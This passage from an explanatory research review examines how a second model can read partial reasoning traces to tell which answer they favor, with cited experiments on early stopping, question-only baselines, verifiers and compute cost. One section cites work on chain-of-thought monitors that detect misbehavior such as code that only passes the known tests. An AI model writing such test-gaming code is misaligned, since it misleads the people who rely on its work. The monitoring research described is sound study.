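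Evidence also suggests that a text can be informative before it states a conclusion. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) placed a written rationale in a model's prompt and measured how accurately the model then answered the question. Removing every sentence that declared the answer made little difference, lowering accuracy by only about half a percentage point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. When the experimenters swapped the answer cues in the text for ones that favored a wrong option, the model followed them only about 6 to 8 percent of the time.

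This model was a receiver, so it could combine the rationale with its own problem-solving. Even so, the result suggests that a reader allowed to draw simple inferences might match the probe earlier in the trace than Gemini, which needed phrases such as "therefore" or "it must be". But it would be harder to tell whether the reader was reporting the trace's answer or its own.

The wording of the question can greatly affect the results from this kind of instrument. *Committed Before Reasoning* used an "oracle", a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Rewording the question raised the same oracle's correct detections on the same activations from 2 out of 16 to 11 out of 16 in a control test. The paper concludes that a negative result from an oracle is weak evidence unless the same wording has succeeded on a known positive case. For a reader of text, a comparable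 control would be a set of prefixes that people agree favor an answer. If the reader still returned "N/A" on most of them, its lag on other prefixes would be little evidence about the text.

### How early answers appear on other tasks

MMLU-Redux consists largely of recall questions. On some other easy tasks, answers appear much later. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen2.5 models after each step of their solutions to 200 grade-school arithmetic problems. After the first step, the models could give fewer than 4 percent of the answers they eventually got right. Each problem takes several calculations, and lucky guesses are rare. How early an answer appears may therefore depend more on whether the question needs intermediate steps than on how hard it is.

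Language model agents, which choose actions as well as answers, often mention an action as a decision before they are committed to it, so a reader that took the first such mention as the agent's leaning would often name an action too early. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked how strongly agents favored their eventual action at successive points in the trace. The median agent committed to its action 49 percent of the way through, while the first mention of an action as a decision came at a median of 30 percent. The agent committed before that mention in only 37 percent of cases.

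These agents wrote a median of 524 more tokens after committing. They committed later in longer traces, at a median of 32 percent of the way through the shortest quarter of traces and 60 percent through the longest quarter. Even when an agent gave its preferred action a probability above 0.9, there was a 9 percent chance that its preference would change at least once before the end.

Figures for "theater" can differ widely even for the same questions, because researchers define it differently. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) count a step as theater if it comes after the first point at which a forced answer is correct, a definition that involves no reader. They trained probes to recognize such steps, and for most of their tasks they report the share of traces whose overall probe score exceeds 0.9. On MMLU-Redux, that share was 1.6 percent for the 7B distilled version of R1 after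 further reinforcement learning.

This doesn't contradict the large gaps in Boppana and colleagues' curves, since a trace can contain a lot of text after the answer is available and still fall short of such a high threshold. The pattern across tasks also differs, however. By Parekh and Goyal's measure, theater was least common on grade-school arithmetic, at 0.6 percent, and much more common on competitive programming, a harder task, at 27 percent. Both results came from an 8-billion-parameter distilled model.

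## Should the reader see the original question?

A reader that doesn't see the question may not know what would count as an answer. In the invented dice problem, the trace gives a probability of 6/36 before it gets to m + n. A reader without the problem could sensibly report 1/6 at that point, and the experimenter would mark it wrong because the eventual answer is 7. In the invented planet trace, Mercury "looks like the longest", but option A isn't mentioned, so the reader needs at least the list of options to report a letter.

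But a reader that does see the question can solve it and report its own answer, even if its instructions forbid this.

### What published readers receive

The reader that Boppana and colleagues used had the question and the options, but it did poorly on early prefixes, which suggests that it wasn't simply solving the questions itself. A model that was free to solve them should have done well immediately, at least on the easier MMLU-Redux. This is weaker evidence about later prefixes, where part of the reasoning is already done and finishing it may be easy.

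The candidate extractor that Kang and colleagues built also receives the problem, and could hardly identify the target quantity without it.

Li and colleagues left the question out so that their reader would extract the trace's conclusion rather than the correct answer. The reader received the trace, cut to 6,000 characters, and the question's valid answer letters, which ran from A to J on some sets. Leaving the question out suits traces that have reached a conclusion, because they usually name the chosen letter, but early prefixes seldom do. Sullivan and Koller's readers didn't see the problem either, but they only had to guess a single number.

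A compromise is to describe the form of the answer without giving the question. For the dice problem, the reader's prompt could specify that the answer is the numerator plus the denominator of a fraction in lowest terms. For the planet question, it could list the four options. This would tell the reader what to look for while giving it less information with which to solve the problem itself.

Leaving out the question doesn't fully hide it, however, because traces often restate it. *Reasoning that Travels* quotes a GPT-OSS trace on a competition problem about whole numbers a, b and c that add up to 300. The trace sets out the task, which is to count the solutions that also satisfy a second equation, and reduces that equation to

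100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

At this point the text favors no final answer. But the equation is equivalent to (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100, and counting the possibilities gives 601. A reader that has not seen the question could work this out from the prefix and report 601. It would then be solving the problem, which the experimenter withheld the question to prevent.

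### How much a second model's own ability matters

The best evidence on this comes from the main experiments in *Reasoning that Travels*, which give a second model a trace and score its answer against the correct one. These experiments show how a model's own ability can affect its use of a trace, but not how often a reader told to report the trace's answer would give its own answer instead.

Two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS were the providers, which wrote the traces. Four weaker receivers, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, got the question and a prefix of a trace. The researchers divided each trace into ten similar-length segments, normally at sentence boundaries, and added them one at a time. The table gives the range of accuracy when each model solved the questions with its own full reasoning.

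| Question set | Form of the answer | Providers | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 to 2026 (competition mathematics) | An integer from 0 to 999 | 70–84% | 16–46% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | One of up to ten options | 76–83% | 41–63% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles that assign attributes to houses) | A completed grid | 80–96% | 8–62% |

A receiver answered five times for each prefix, whether it had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first, and its most common answer counted. On two of the sets and on the puzzles, the cue for each answer began "Based on the reasoning so far".

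With the complete trace, the receivers came close to the providers' accuracy, with average gaps of 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Since the receivers were much weaker on their own, they presumably took most of these answers from the trace.

When the receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, their accuracy curves almost overlapped, although their abilities were far apart. The researchers compared these curves with answer leakage, the first explicit appearance of the correct answer in the trace. In 94.5 percent of cases where the provider was right and the receiver answered correctly from at least one prefix, the receiver's first correct answer came at or after leakage. Without room to calculate, the receivers could rarely answer correctly until the answer had appeared in the trace.

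The true figure may be slightly lower, because a program located leakage on AIME by searching for the correct integer anywhere in the trace. If that integer appeared in the working by coincidence, the program would place leakage too early, and more correct answers would seem to come after it.

On MMLU-Pro, the receivers already differed before seeing any of the trace, so those differences must reflect the receivers' prior knowledge and how they choose among options. Their ranking stayed fairly stable until the curves converged near the end. On this benchmark, 64.4 percent of first correct answers came before leakage, though some of these may be lucky guesses, since only the first success counts.

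The ZebraLogic results mix the two patterns. The receivers started with similarly low accuracy, and their accuracy diverged only once the later prefixes contained useful information. Although 40.1 percent of first correct answers came before the trace had stated the whole solution, an average of 82.8 percent of the grid entries had appeared by then. The receivers were filling in the remaining entries or guessing them, and some did this better than others.

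For MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, a DeepSeek model located the leakage using the correct answer and the ten segments, without seeing the question. The researchers checked 50 of its labels for each dataset and agreed with all of them, but a reader that isn't told which answer to look for has a harder task.

### What changes when the second model can think

Allowing the receivers to continue the reasoning reversed the AIME result, with 88.1 percent of first correct answers coming before leakage. On ZebraLogic, the receivers needed 37.7 percent of the entries on average, compared with 82.8 percent when they had to answer at once.

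The researchers also examined 494 AIME prefixes that didn't yet contain the correct answer but let a receiver solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. They used a language model to sort the prefixes and agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked. About 48 percent of the prefixes mainly set up an approach, such as a way to break the problem into cases, and this was enough for the receiver to find the answer itself. Another 47 percent contained partial calculations, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

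A reader that sees the question and thinks before it reports could work out the answer itself. On a hard mathematics problem, it might name the eventual answer long before the trace favors any number, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the trace already favored that answer. Making the reader respond immediately should reduce this risk on questions that take many steps. It helps much less on factual questions, where the reader may recognize the right option at once.

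### Stopping when several receivers agree

*Reasoning that Travels* also tested whether agreement among receivers could show that a partial trace was sufficient. Under the one-step rule, the provider stops at the first prefix from which all the receivers give the same answer. Under the two-step rule, it stops once they have all agreed on the same answer at two consecutive prefixes. If they never agree, the receivers get the complete trace. The table gives the results for groups of four receivers, with the change in accuracy measured against the provider's own.

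| Question set and rule | Answering at once: change in accuracy | Share of trace used | After more reasoning: change in accuracy | Share of trace used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one step | −11.9 points | 68% | −3.3 points | 60% |
| AIME, two steps | +1.5 | 82% | −0.7 | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro, one step | −7.5 | 52% | −2.0 | 53% |
| MMLU-Pro, two steps | −2.8 | 67% | −0.7 | 56% |
| ZebraLogic, one step | −3.8 | 86% | −0.2 | 81% |
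| ZebraLogic, two steps | −0.6 | 94% | +0.3 | 89% |

Smaller groups of receivers agree sooner but make more mistakes. With two receivers answering AIME problems immediately, the one-step rule used 51 percent of the trace but lost 27 points of accuracy, while the two-step rule lost about 6 points. When the receivers continue the reasoning, the savings are smaller than the table shows, because it doesn't count the text the receivers write.

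The two-step rule works better on AIME largely because it usually delays agreement until the trace has stated the answer. With four receivers answering at once, 67 percent of one-step agreements came after leakage, compared with 92 percent of two-step agreements. On MMLU-Pro, the receivers agreed after reading shorter prefixes, probably because of shared subject knowledge. An experimenter who takes agreement among several readers as proof that the text favors an answer could therefore be wrong, because readers that can all answer the question without the trace will agree whatever it contains.

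### The question-only baseline

A simple correction is to find out how well the reader does with no trace. Its uplift is

uplift = agreement with the question and prefix − agreement with the question alone.

If a reader matches the eventual answer on 85 percent of prefixes, and on 80 percent of the same questions with no trace, the uplift from the trace is 5 percentage points. If it matches on 60 percent of a harder set with the trace and 30 percent without it, the uplift is 30 points, even though the agreement is lower.

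Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, formalize this difference for monitors that read traces to detect misbehavior, such as code that only passes the known tests. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y whatever the monitor has to predict. They compare the best possible monitor that sees X and Z with the best possible one that sees only X, and prove that the difference in accuracy, δ, satisfies

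0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the prefix Z reveals about the eventual answer Y to a reader who already has the prompt X. If the prefix reveals 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), the uplift can't exceed 20 points. The limit reaches 100 points at 0.5 nats, so it rules nothing out from there upward. The eventual answer to a four-option question can carry up to about 1.39 nats, so the bound is informative only when the prefix reveals very little.

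A real reader's uplift can be negative, although an ideal monitor's can't, because an ideal monitor could always ignore the trace. Suppose a reader associates Venus with long days and guesses Venus from the planet question alone. After step 3 of the trace, it correctly reports that the text favors Mercury. The trace's final answer is Venus, so this accurate reading lowers the uplift by replacing a guess that matched the final answer with one that doesn't.

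The question-only run also needs its own instruction. Under Boppana and colleagues' prompt, a reader that follows instructions should return "N/A" every time the trace is empty. That run checks whether the reader follows the prompt, but measuring what it could have answered from its own knowledge requires a prompt that lets it solve the question.

### What uplift can and can't correct

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline with seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice sets. They stopped each trace after a fixed number of tokens and gave the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens to a second model, the receiver, which chose an answer. They scored that choice against the correct answer. The receivers were Jev, which scores a fixed list of options without writing any text, and GPT-6 Luna, tested through two interfaces.

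| Model that answers | Question only | Traces stopped at 500 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 68.0% | 73.9% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing an option | 54.2% | 67.2% | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing an answer | 55.2% | 67.0% | 11.8 |
| The reasoning model itself, by forced answering | 53.4% | 65.5% | 12.1 |

Jev did best with the partial traces but gained the least from them. Most of its advantage was there before it saw any reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it answered 84.5 percent of questions correctly with no trace, while the reasoning models averaged 86.1 percent after finishing theirs. A set with so small a gap is a weak test of whether Jev reads traces well. Jev has more room to improve on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, where it scored 32.2 percent from the questions alone and the finished traces averaged 48.9 percent.

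Wang and colleagues kept a reasoning model's own answer in every row if it had finished within 500 tokens, so these gains don't come entirely from the second model's use of the trace. The finished traces averaged 76.9 percent across all five sets, which left Jev less to gain than Luna. Jev's small gain therefore doesn't mean that it used the text poorly.

Wang and colleagues usefully separate the questions that the trace fixes from those it hurts. Suppose a reader matches the eventual answer on 70 of 100 questions with no trace. With a prefix, it matches 12 of the other 30 but loses 4 of the original 70. The fix rate is 12 percent and the hurt rate is 4 percent, so the uplift is 8 points. The 30 questions it had missed are the most informative, because the reader's first guess can't explain a match there.

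Even a large uplift doesn't prove that the reader reported what the text favored. As the AIME receivers that continued the reasoning show, a partial trace can help a model solve a problem it couldn't solve from the question alone, and subtracting the question-only score leaves that whole improvement in the uplift. In the example with 300, a reader that needed the trace's algebra to reach 601 would score zero on that problem from the question alone, so it would get full credit for 601 even though the text didn't yet favor that answer.

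Subtracting the baseline can also understate how much the reader relies on the text. Suppose a reader follows the instruction to base every report on the text, and its reports match 85 percent of eventual answers. If it could have answered 80 percent of the questions by itself, its uplift is still only 5 points. The baseline measures how much of the agreement the reader's own knowledge could explain, but that knowledge may actually account for far less.

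### An earlier version from research on explanations

This correction goes back to research on simulatability, the extent to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether a model's written explanation helps an observer do this. They used a language model as the observer and tested it with the question and explanation together, the question alone, and the explanation alone. During training, they randomly hid either the question or the explanation so that the observer would learn to use both.

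For each example, they subtracted the question-only result from the result with both inputs. The score is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if nothing changes. They then divided the examples by whether the explanation alone was enough to predict the output, which they called leaking. They averaged the scores within each group and took the mean of the two averages:

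LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁),

where LAS₁ is the average for leaking explanations and LAS₀ is the average for the rest. Leaking here means that the observer can predict the model's output from the text alone, whether or not the text states it or the output is correct. It is therefore a broader idea than answer leakage in *Reasoning that Travels*.

Applied to 100 invented prefixes, the calculation might look like this.

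| Is the prefix alone enough? | Prefixes | Matches with question and prefix | Matches with question alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 57 | 45 | 20 points |
| No | 40 | 22 | 20 | 5 points |

The ordinary uplift is 79 − 65 = 14 points, and the leakage-adjusted score is (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 points. For a reader study, the two rows are more useful than their average. Hase and colleagues wanted to discount explanations that merely give away the output, but an experimenter studying a partial trace wants to know whether the text gives away the answer.

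Their results show how misleading raw accuracy can be. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the observer predicted one model's outputs with 93.7 percent accuracy when it saw the explanations, but that model's adjusted score was −15.8 points. The score was negative because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer.

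Three of the researchers then took the observer's role on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage correlated moderately with the language model's, at 0.53, but the scores for individual examples correlated at only 0.29. In most cases where people and the model disagreed about leakage, people could predict the output from the explanation and the model couldn't. A reader that fails without the question may likewise have missed something that a person would see in the text. The explanations were much shorter than modern reasoning traces, so these figures may not carry over.

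### A test with and without the question

The most direct test would give one reader the same prefixes with and without the question, and add controls for the reader's own knowledge. It should use traces that end on a wrong answer, like the planet trace, which ends on Venus instead of Mercury. The table shows what two extreme models would report after step 5 of that trace, assuming the solver has the relevant astronomy knowledge.

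| Input | A model that only reads the trace | A model that only solves the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question and prefix | Venus | Mercury |
| Prefix and options, no question | Venus | Mercury if it can reconstruct the question, otherwise N/A |
| Question, no prefix | N/A | Mercury |
| Question and a trace from another question | N/A | Mercury |

Real readers will fall somewhere between the two. If a reader reports Venus with and without the question, the text is probably enough to identify the favored answer. If it reports Venus only with the question, it may need the question to interpret the text. If it switches from Venus to Mercury when the question is added, that would be strong evidence that it is solving the question itself.

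The mismatched trace in the last row shows whether any long piece of reasoning changes the reader's report. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses a similar control for a model that answers questions from documents. The control trace comes from another question, has the same length, and doesn't contain the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, it would also help if the mismatched trace ended with an option letter. A reader that repeats this letter is copying the last choice in the trace without checking that the reasoning belongs to the question.

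The same experiments suggest testing the last line separately. With only the final line of its own trace, the model stayed within 2.0 percentage points of its accuracy with the whole trace. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. These were complete traces, but a reader might rely just as heavily on the last line of a prefix, and then the test would show little about how the reader uses the rest of the prefix.

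A stricter control compares two runs in which the reasoning model gives different answers to the same question. The question and the reader's knowledge are the same for both, so if the reader's reports consistently match each run's final answer, the difference must come from the text of the traces. If the reader gives the same report for both, either it is solving the question itself or the prefixes haven't yet diverged. However, such pairs exist only for questions the model answers inconsistently, which are probably harder than average.

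A trace may restate the question, which would reveal it to the reader even when the experimenter withholds it. To check for this, the experimenter could give the reader only the opening of the trace, before any real reasoning, and have it solve whatever problem it finds there. If the reader often succeeds, the comparison should leave out the traces that restate the question or remove the restatements.

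The test also needs enough traces that end in a wrong answer. If a reasoning model is right 90 percent of the time, 1,000 questions yield about 100 such traces. If agreement on those is 50 percent, the standard error is 5 points, so a 20-point difference between inputs would be clear but a 5-point difference would not.

Existing studies have run parts of this test. Hase and colleagues compared all three combinations of question and text, but on short explanations. Wang and colleagues ran the question-only baseline on reasoning traces and scored the results against the correct answer. Sullivan and Koller withheld the question, as did Li and colleagues. The code and outputs from *Reasoning that Travels* are public, so someone could count how often, when the provider was wrong, each receiver gave the same wrong answer. This would show how far receivers follow a trace to a mistake, but a reader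 with different instructions would still need its own test.

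## Does a larger reader give a better reading?

A larger model is usually better at following a long argument, which should improve its reports. It is also better at answering the question itself, which can raise its score without improving its reading. When the reasoning model is right, both abilities increase agreement with the eventual answer, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the larger model read the trace better or just answered the question better.

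### What each ability predicts

Suppose the text favors the eventual answer in 40 of 100 prefixes and favors nothing in the other 60. Let r be the chance that the reader recognizes a leaning that is there. On the other 60 prefixes it should abstain, but suppose that half the time it reports its own answer instead, which matches the eventual answer with probability k. If abstentions count as misses,

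agreement = 0.4r + 0.6 × 0.5 × k.

If r is 0.6 for a small reader and 0.9 for a large one, the difference adds 12 points on any set of questions. The gain from solving the questions, however, depends on how hard they are.

| Questions | k (small, large) | Small reader | Large reader | Gain from reading | Gain from solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7, 0.9 | 45% | 63% | 12 points | 6 points |
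| Medium | 0.2, 0.7 | 30% | 57% | 12 | 15 |
| Hard | 0.05, 0.1 | 25.5% | 39% | 12 | 1.5 |

Solving the question instead of reading the trace distorts the comparison most on medium-difficulty questions, which the large reader can often answer and the small one can't. It inflates both readers' scores on easy questions and barely affects either on hard ones. The gain from better reading probably also varies with difficulty, because hard questions tend to have longer traces, which should increase a large reader's advantage in following them. If a larger reader does better mainly on questions it can't solve, that is good evidence that it reads better.

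Traces that end in a wrong answer make it easier to distinguish better reading from better solving, because better reading raises the reader's agreement with the trace's final answer, while better solving tends to lower it.

No published experiment appears to have compared how often a small and a large reader name the eventual answer when given the same prefixes. Sullivan and Koller tested three readers, but all were small. The available comparisons come from related tasks.

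### Swapping one large extractor for another

Kang and colleagues' candidate extractor marks the lines of a finished trace that state a possible answer. They ran it with two models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two prompts. For all four combinations, they plotted the position of the first candidate as its line number divided by the number of lines in the trace. For each reasoning model, the four distributions were similar.

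The plots don't show whether the extractors agreed on individual traces. If one extractor finds the first candidate 30 percent of the way through trace A and 70 percent of the way through trace B, and the other finds the reverse, their distributions are identical. The comparison also covers only the first candidate, but tracking a change of answer depends on later candidates.

Both models also have more than 100 billion parameters. If performance levels off above some size, two models above that size will give similar results even if smaller models do worse. A model with 3 billion parameters might overlook candidates in a long trace or confuse an intermediate result with the requested quantity, and this swap couldn't show that.

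### A detector with 1.7 billion parameters

Kang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on a narrower task. GPT-OSS-120B first labeled whether each line in a collection of traces contained a candidate answer. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters then learned to predict those labels from the question and a single sentence. This detector does not have to follow a long argument, and it gives a yes or no without naming the candidate.

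The researchers used the detector to stop the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at its first candidate. They also tried adding a second 1.7B model, which reads only the question and predicts whether the trace is likely to correct a wrong answer. If it predicts that a correction is likely, the reasoning model continues until its third candidate. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

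| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 15,125 | |
| First candidate | 80.9% | 10,601 | 29.9% |
| First or third candidate, depending on the question | 81.8% | 11,414 | 24.5% |

The question classifier reduced the accuracy loss from 3.8 to 2.9 points. It helped on four of the benchmarks and slightly hurt on the AMC. Token savings varied with difficulty. Stopping at the first candidate saved 49.4 percent of the tokens on Math500, with a loss of 3.0 points, but only 23.2 percent on the 2025 AIME, with a loss of 5.8 points.

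These results test the detector only indirectly, because even a perfect detector would lose whatever accuracy the model gains after its first candidate. That gain was between 1.4 and 3.5 points for the eight models in the main analysis, which leaves roughly 0.3 to 2.4 of the 3.8 points lost for the detector's own mistakes, such as stopping at an intermediate result. A small model can therefore do fairly well at spotting stated answers, at least after training on a larger model's labels. These results don't show whether it could tell which answer a whole prefix favors.

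### FlashThink's verification models

Jiang and colleagues tried verification models of several sizes in FlashThink, their method for stopping a reasoning trace early. These models judge whether a partial trace is sufficient to answer the question but don't output an answer, so the results can't show how accurately a model of any size identifies the answer the trace favors.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first with only a prompt and then with further training. The table shows accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of reasoning tokens saved.

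| Reasoning model and questions | Full trace | Prompted verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 92.9% | 94.0% (91%) | 93.6% (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 67.7% | 67.7% (64%) | 68.8% (70%) |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 92.7% | 92.7% (90%) | 94.8% (93%) |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 58.6% | 58.1% (65%) | 62.7% (76%) |

Over four benchmarks, the prompted verifier saved 77 percent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens, and the average score hardly changed.

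Training increased the savings in all four rows, but the GPQA-Diamond results are doubtful. Jiang and colleagues trained on GPQA Main and GPQA Extended, which both contain the Diamond questions. They used 994 training questions, the combined size of the two full sets (448 and 546), so they apparently didn't remove the test questions. QwQ's gain of about 4 points over its full traces is also only eight questions.

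Verifiers of several sizes were tested with DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, larger Qwen2.5 verifiers let the reasoning run longer, which saved fewer tokens but lost less accuracy. With Qwen3 verifiers, accuracy was similar at every size and the token savings fluctuated. The trends on GPQA-Diamond were similar. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that the larger verifiers were more cautious. If they had approved a prefix whenever they could finish the problem themselves, they would have stopped traces sooner than the smaller ones, but they stopped them later.

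*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) surveys methods of this kind and tests ten of them. It lists FlashThink but doesn't test it. The closest method it tests, DTSR-1, takes the reasoning model's own partial trace and adds a request at the end to judge whether the reasoning so far is sufficient.

| Reasoning model | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped by DTSR-1 |
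|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 59.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.1% | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 82.1% | 53.9% |

Averaged across mathematics and science questions, DTSR-1 barely changed Gemma's accuracy but left Qwen3.5-9B only slightly more accurate than when it answered without any reasoning. These models were judging their own traces, so the same may not happen with a separate verifier. Still, the audit is a reason to test FlashThink independently before assuming that its high accuracy carries over to other models.

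FlashThink's savings figures also don't count any reasoning that the model moves into its answer. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning and looked for signs of this, such as "wait" in the answer or a new thinking marker. They found such signs in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops, but in almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's.

### Can weaker models use stronger models' traces?

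In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial traces from 12 reasoning models to two small receiver models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). The questions came from MATH (competition problems), GPQA and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They cut each trace after every third sentence and let a receiver continue for up to 1,024 tokens. Their main score, transfer utility, is the receiver's average accuracy over the whole length of a trace, using only traces that ended correctly.

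The larger receiver scored higher on all three sets, with 53 percent against 36 on MATH, 57 against 53 on GPQA and 51 against 44 on the LSAT. But the two receivers ranked the 12 reasoning models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.96 and 0.93. A small receiver may therefore be enough to rank reasoning models by how usable their traces are.

The strongest reasoning models didn't always write the most useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Its MATH traces averaged 581 tokens, compared with 2,164 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked first. Short traces may leave out steps that a weak model needs, so the reader's size could matter more when the reasoning model writes short traces.

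#### Following an argument without being able to solve the problem

In another experiment, Roytburg and colleagues asked small models whether a complete trace was correct. A larger model made one set of wrong traces by inserting an error and carrying it through to the final answer. The last two columns below give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong traces the monitor caught and the share of correct traces it accepted. Guessing gives about 50 percent.

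| Monitor | MATH problems solved alone | Checking MATH traces | Checking GPQA traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.5% | 40.0% | 52.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 21.4% | 86.5% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21.4% | 85.2% | 54.4% |

The three models solved almost the same share of the MATH problems alone, but two were far better at checking someone else's solution. This suggests that following an argument and solving the problem are partly separate abilities. It also suggests that the benefit of size can level off early, since the 7B model did no better than the 3.8B one. But the models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. The solo scores may also be too low, because the MATH prompt contained instructions both to reason step by step and to respond with only the final answer.

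On GPQA, all three monitors were close to chance. Roytburg and colleagues think that checking graduate-level science takes factual knowledge that the small models lack. A reader only has to identify which answer the text favors, not check the science, so it should need less of this knowledge.

Tests with larger receivers also show that a model that solves more problems alone does not always make better use of a trace. On 151 MATH problems, Llama-3.3-70B's solo accuracy was 53 points above the average of the two small receivers, while Qwen2.5-14B's was 5 points above it. With partial traces, however, the 14B model averaged between 71 and 96 percent and the 70B model between 62 and 85 percent, depending on which reasoning model had written the traces.

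Part of the 14B model's advantage may come from its family, since traces from related models may be easier for it to interpret. Its lead over Phi-3-Mini on MATH was 33 points for traces from reasoning models built on Qwen and 24 points for traces from the others. A fair test of size should therefore use readers from one family.

#### Signs of solving on wrong traces

Roytburg and colleagues also gave the receivers traces that ended in a wrong answer. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini still answered correctly 18.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Correct answers were the goal, but many of them would have been errors for a reader meant to report the trace's answer. Some prefixes may have favored the correct answer before the reasoning went wrong, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the receiver solved the problem itself. The two receivers did about equally well on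 wrong traces from GPQA and the LSAT, so the larger one's advantage was specific to mathematics.

#### A 12-billion-parameter model that names an option

Roytburg and colleagues used a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters to find where traces first state the correct answer. Given one sentence and some preceding context, the model replied with an option's letter if the sentence concluded that the option was the answer, and with "N" otherwise. Unlike FlashThink's verifiers and the 1.7B detector, it names an answer, but it was used to identify stated conclusions, not weaker leanings.

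The researchers tested the 12B model's ability to identify conclusions on 105 GPQA and LSAT sentences that they had labeled by hand, 28 of which stated one. About a third of the conclusions it reported were false positives, and it missed a quarter of the real ones. The sample is small, but it shows that a 12B model makes errors even on this limited task. They didn't report the same test with a larger model, so it is unclear whether size would help.

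### What it costs to read a trace

Size also affects cost, especially when a reader has to read the same trace many times. Suppose an experimenter cuts a 10,000-token trace at 20 evenly spaced points. The prefixes contain 500, 1,000, 1,500 and so on up to 10,000 tokens. If the reader starts afresh each time, it reads

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 trace tokens.

For a trace of T tokens and K evenly spaced cuts, the reader processes T(K + 1)/2 trace tokens in total, so doubling the number of cuts almost doubles that total.

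Prefix caching avoids most of this repetition. The software stores the reader's intermediate results (the key-value cache), so at the next cut the reader processes only the 500 new tokens. Over all 20 cuts, it reads the trace once, 10,000 tokens in total.

The reader can reuse its cache only if everything before the new text stays the same. The question and rules should therefore come first, then the trace, then a short request for the report. If the prompt begins with the current position in the trace, it changes at every cut and the reader has to start again. One method's original prompt asked for a score in a new chat, which discarded the cache, so Nguyen and colleagues moved the request to directly after the partial trace. Cached results are also specific to the model that computed them, so a separate reader can't use the reasoning model's cache and has to read the trace at least once.

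The next table compares several setups, assuming 400 tokens for the question and rules and 100 for the closing request. The detector reads 400 sentences of 25 tokens each, with a 100-token question before every sentence. For models that use all their parameters on every token, compute is roughly proportional to tokens times parameters. This estimate ignores the extra compute needed to relate each token to a long preceding text.

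| Setup | Trace tokens | Other tokens | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B reader, each prefix afresh | 105,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 70B reader with caching | 10,000 | 2,400 | 11 |
| 7B reader, each prefix afresh | 105,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 7B reader with caching | 10,000 | 2,400 | 1.1 |
| 1.7B sentence detector | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1.1 |

Caching saves about as much compute as replacing the 70B reader with a 7B one. The 7B reader with caching uses about as much compute as the much smaller detector, which rereads the question with every sentence. Caching the question would reduce the detector's compute to about 0.2.

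A sentence-level detector can't detect an answer until the trace states one. In Roytburg and colleagues' correct traces, the first stated answer that their 12B model found came at a median of 88 percent of the way through the trace on GPQA and 89 percent on the LSAT.

In live use, reading the trace takes compute, which offsets some of the saving from stopping the reasoning early. Suppose a 32B model would write 10,000 tokens, but a 7B verifier stops it after 2,500. Without counting the verifier's reading, this saves 75 percent of the compute. If the verifier rereads the whole trace so far every 500 tokens, it reads 7,500 tokens in total, and the saving falls to 59 percent by the same rough measure. If it does this every 100 tokens, it reads 32,500 tokens and the saving falls to 4 percent. With caching, it reads only 2,500 tokens however often it checks, and the saving is about 70 percent,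 before counting the prompts.

FlashThink's reported savings don't include this reading. Nguyen and colleagues' measure would also miss most of the verifier's compute, because it counts only generated tokens and a yes-or-no verdict takes very few. Reading is faster than writing, though, because a model can process many input tokens in parallel but generates output one token at a time. A verifier that saves little compute could therefore still shorten the user's wait considerably.

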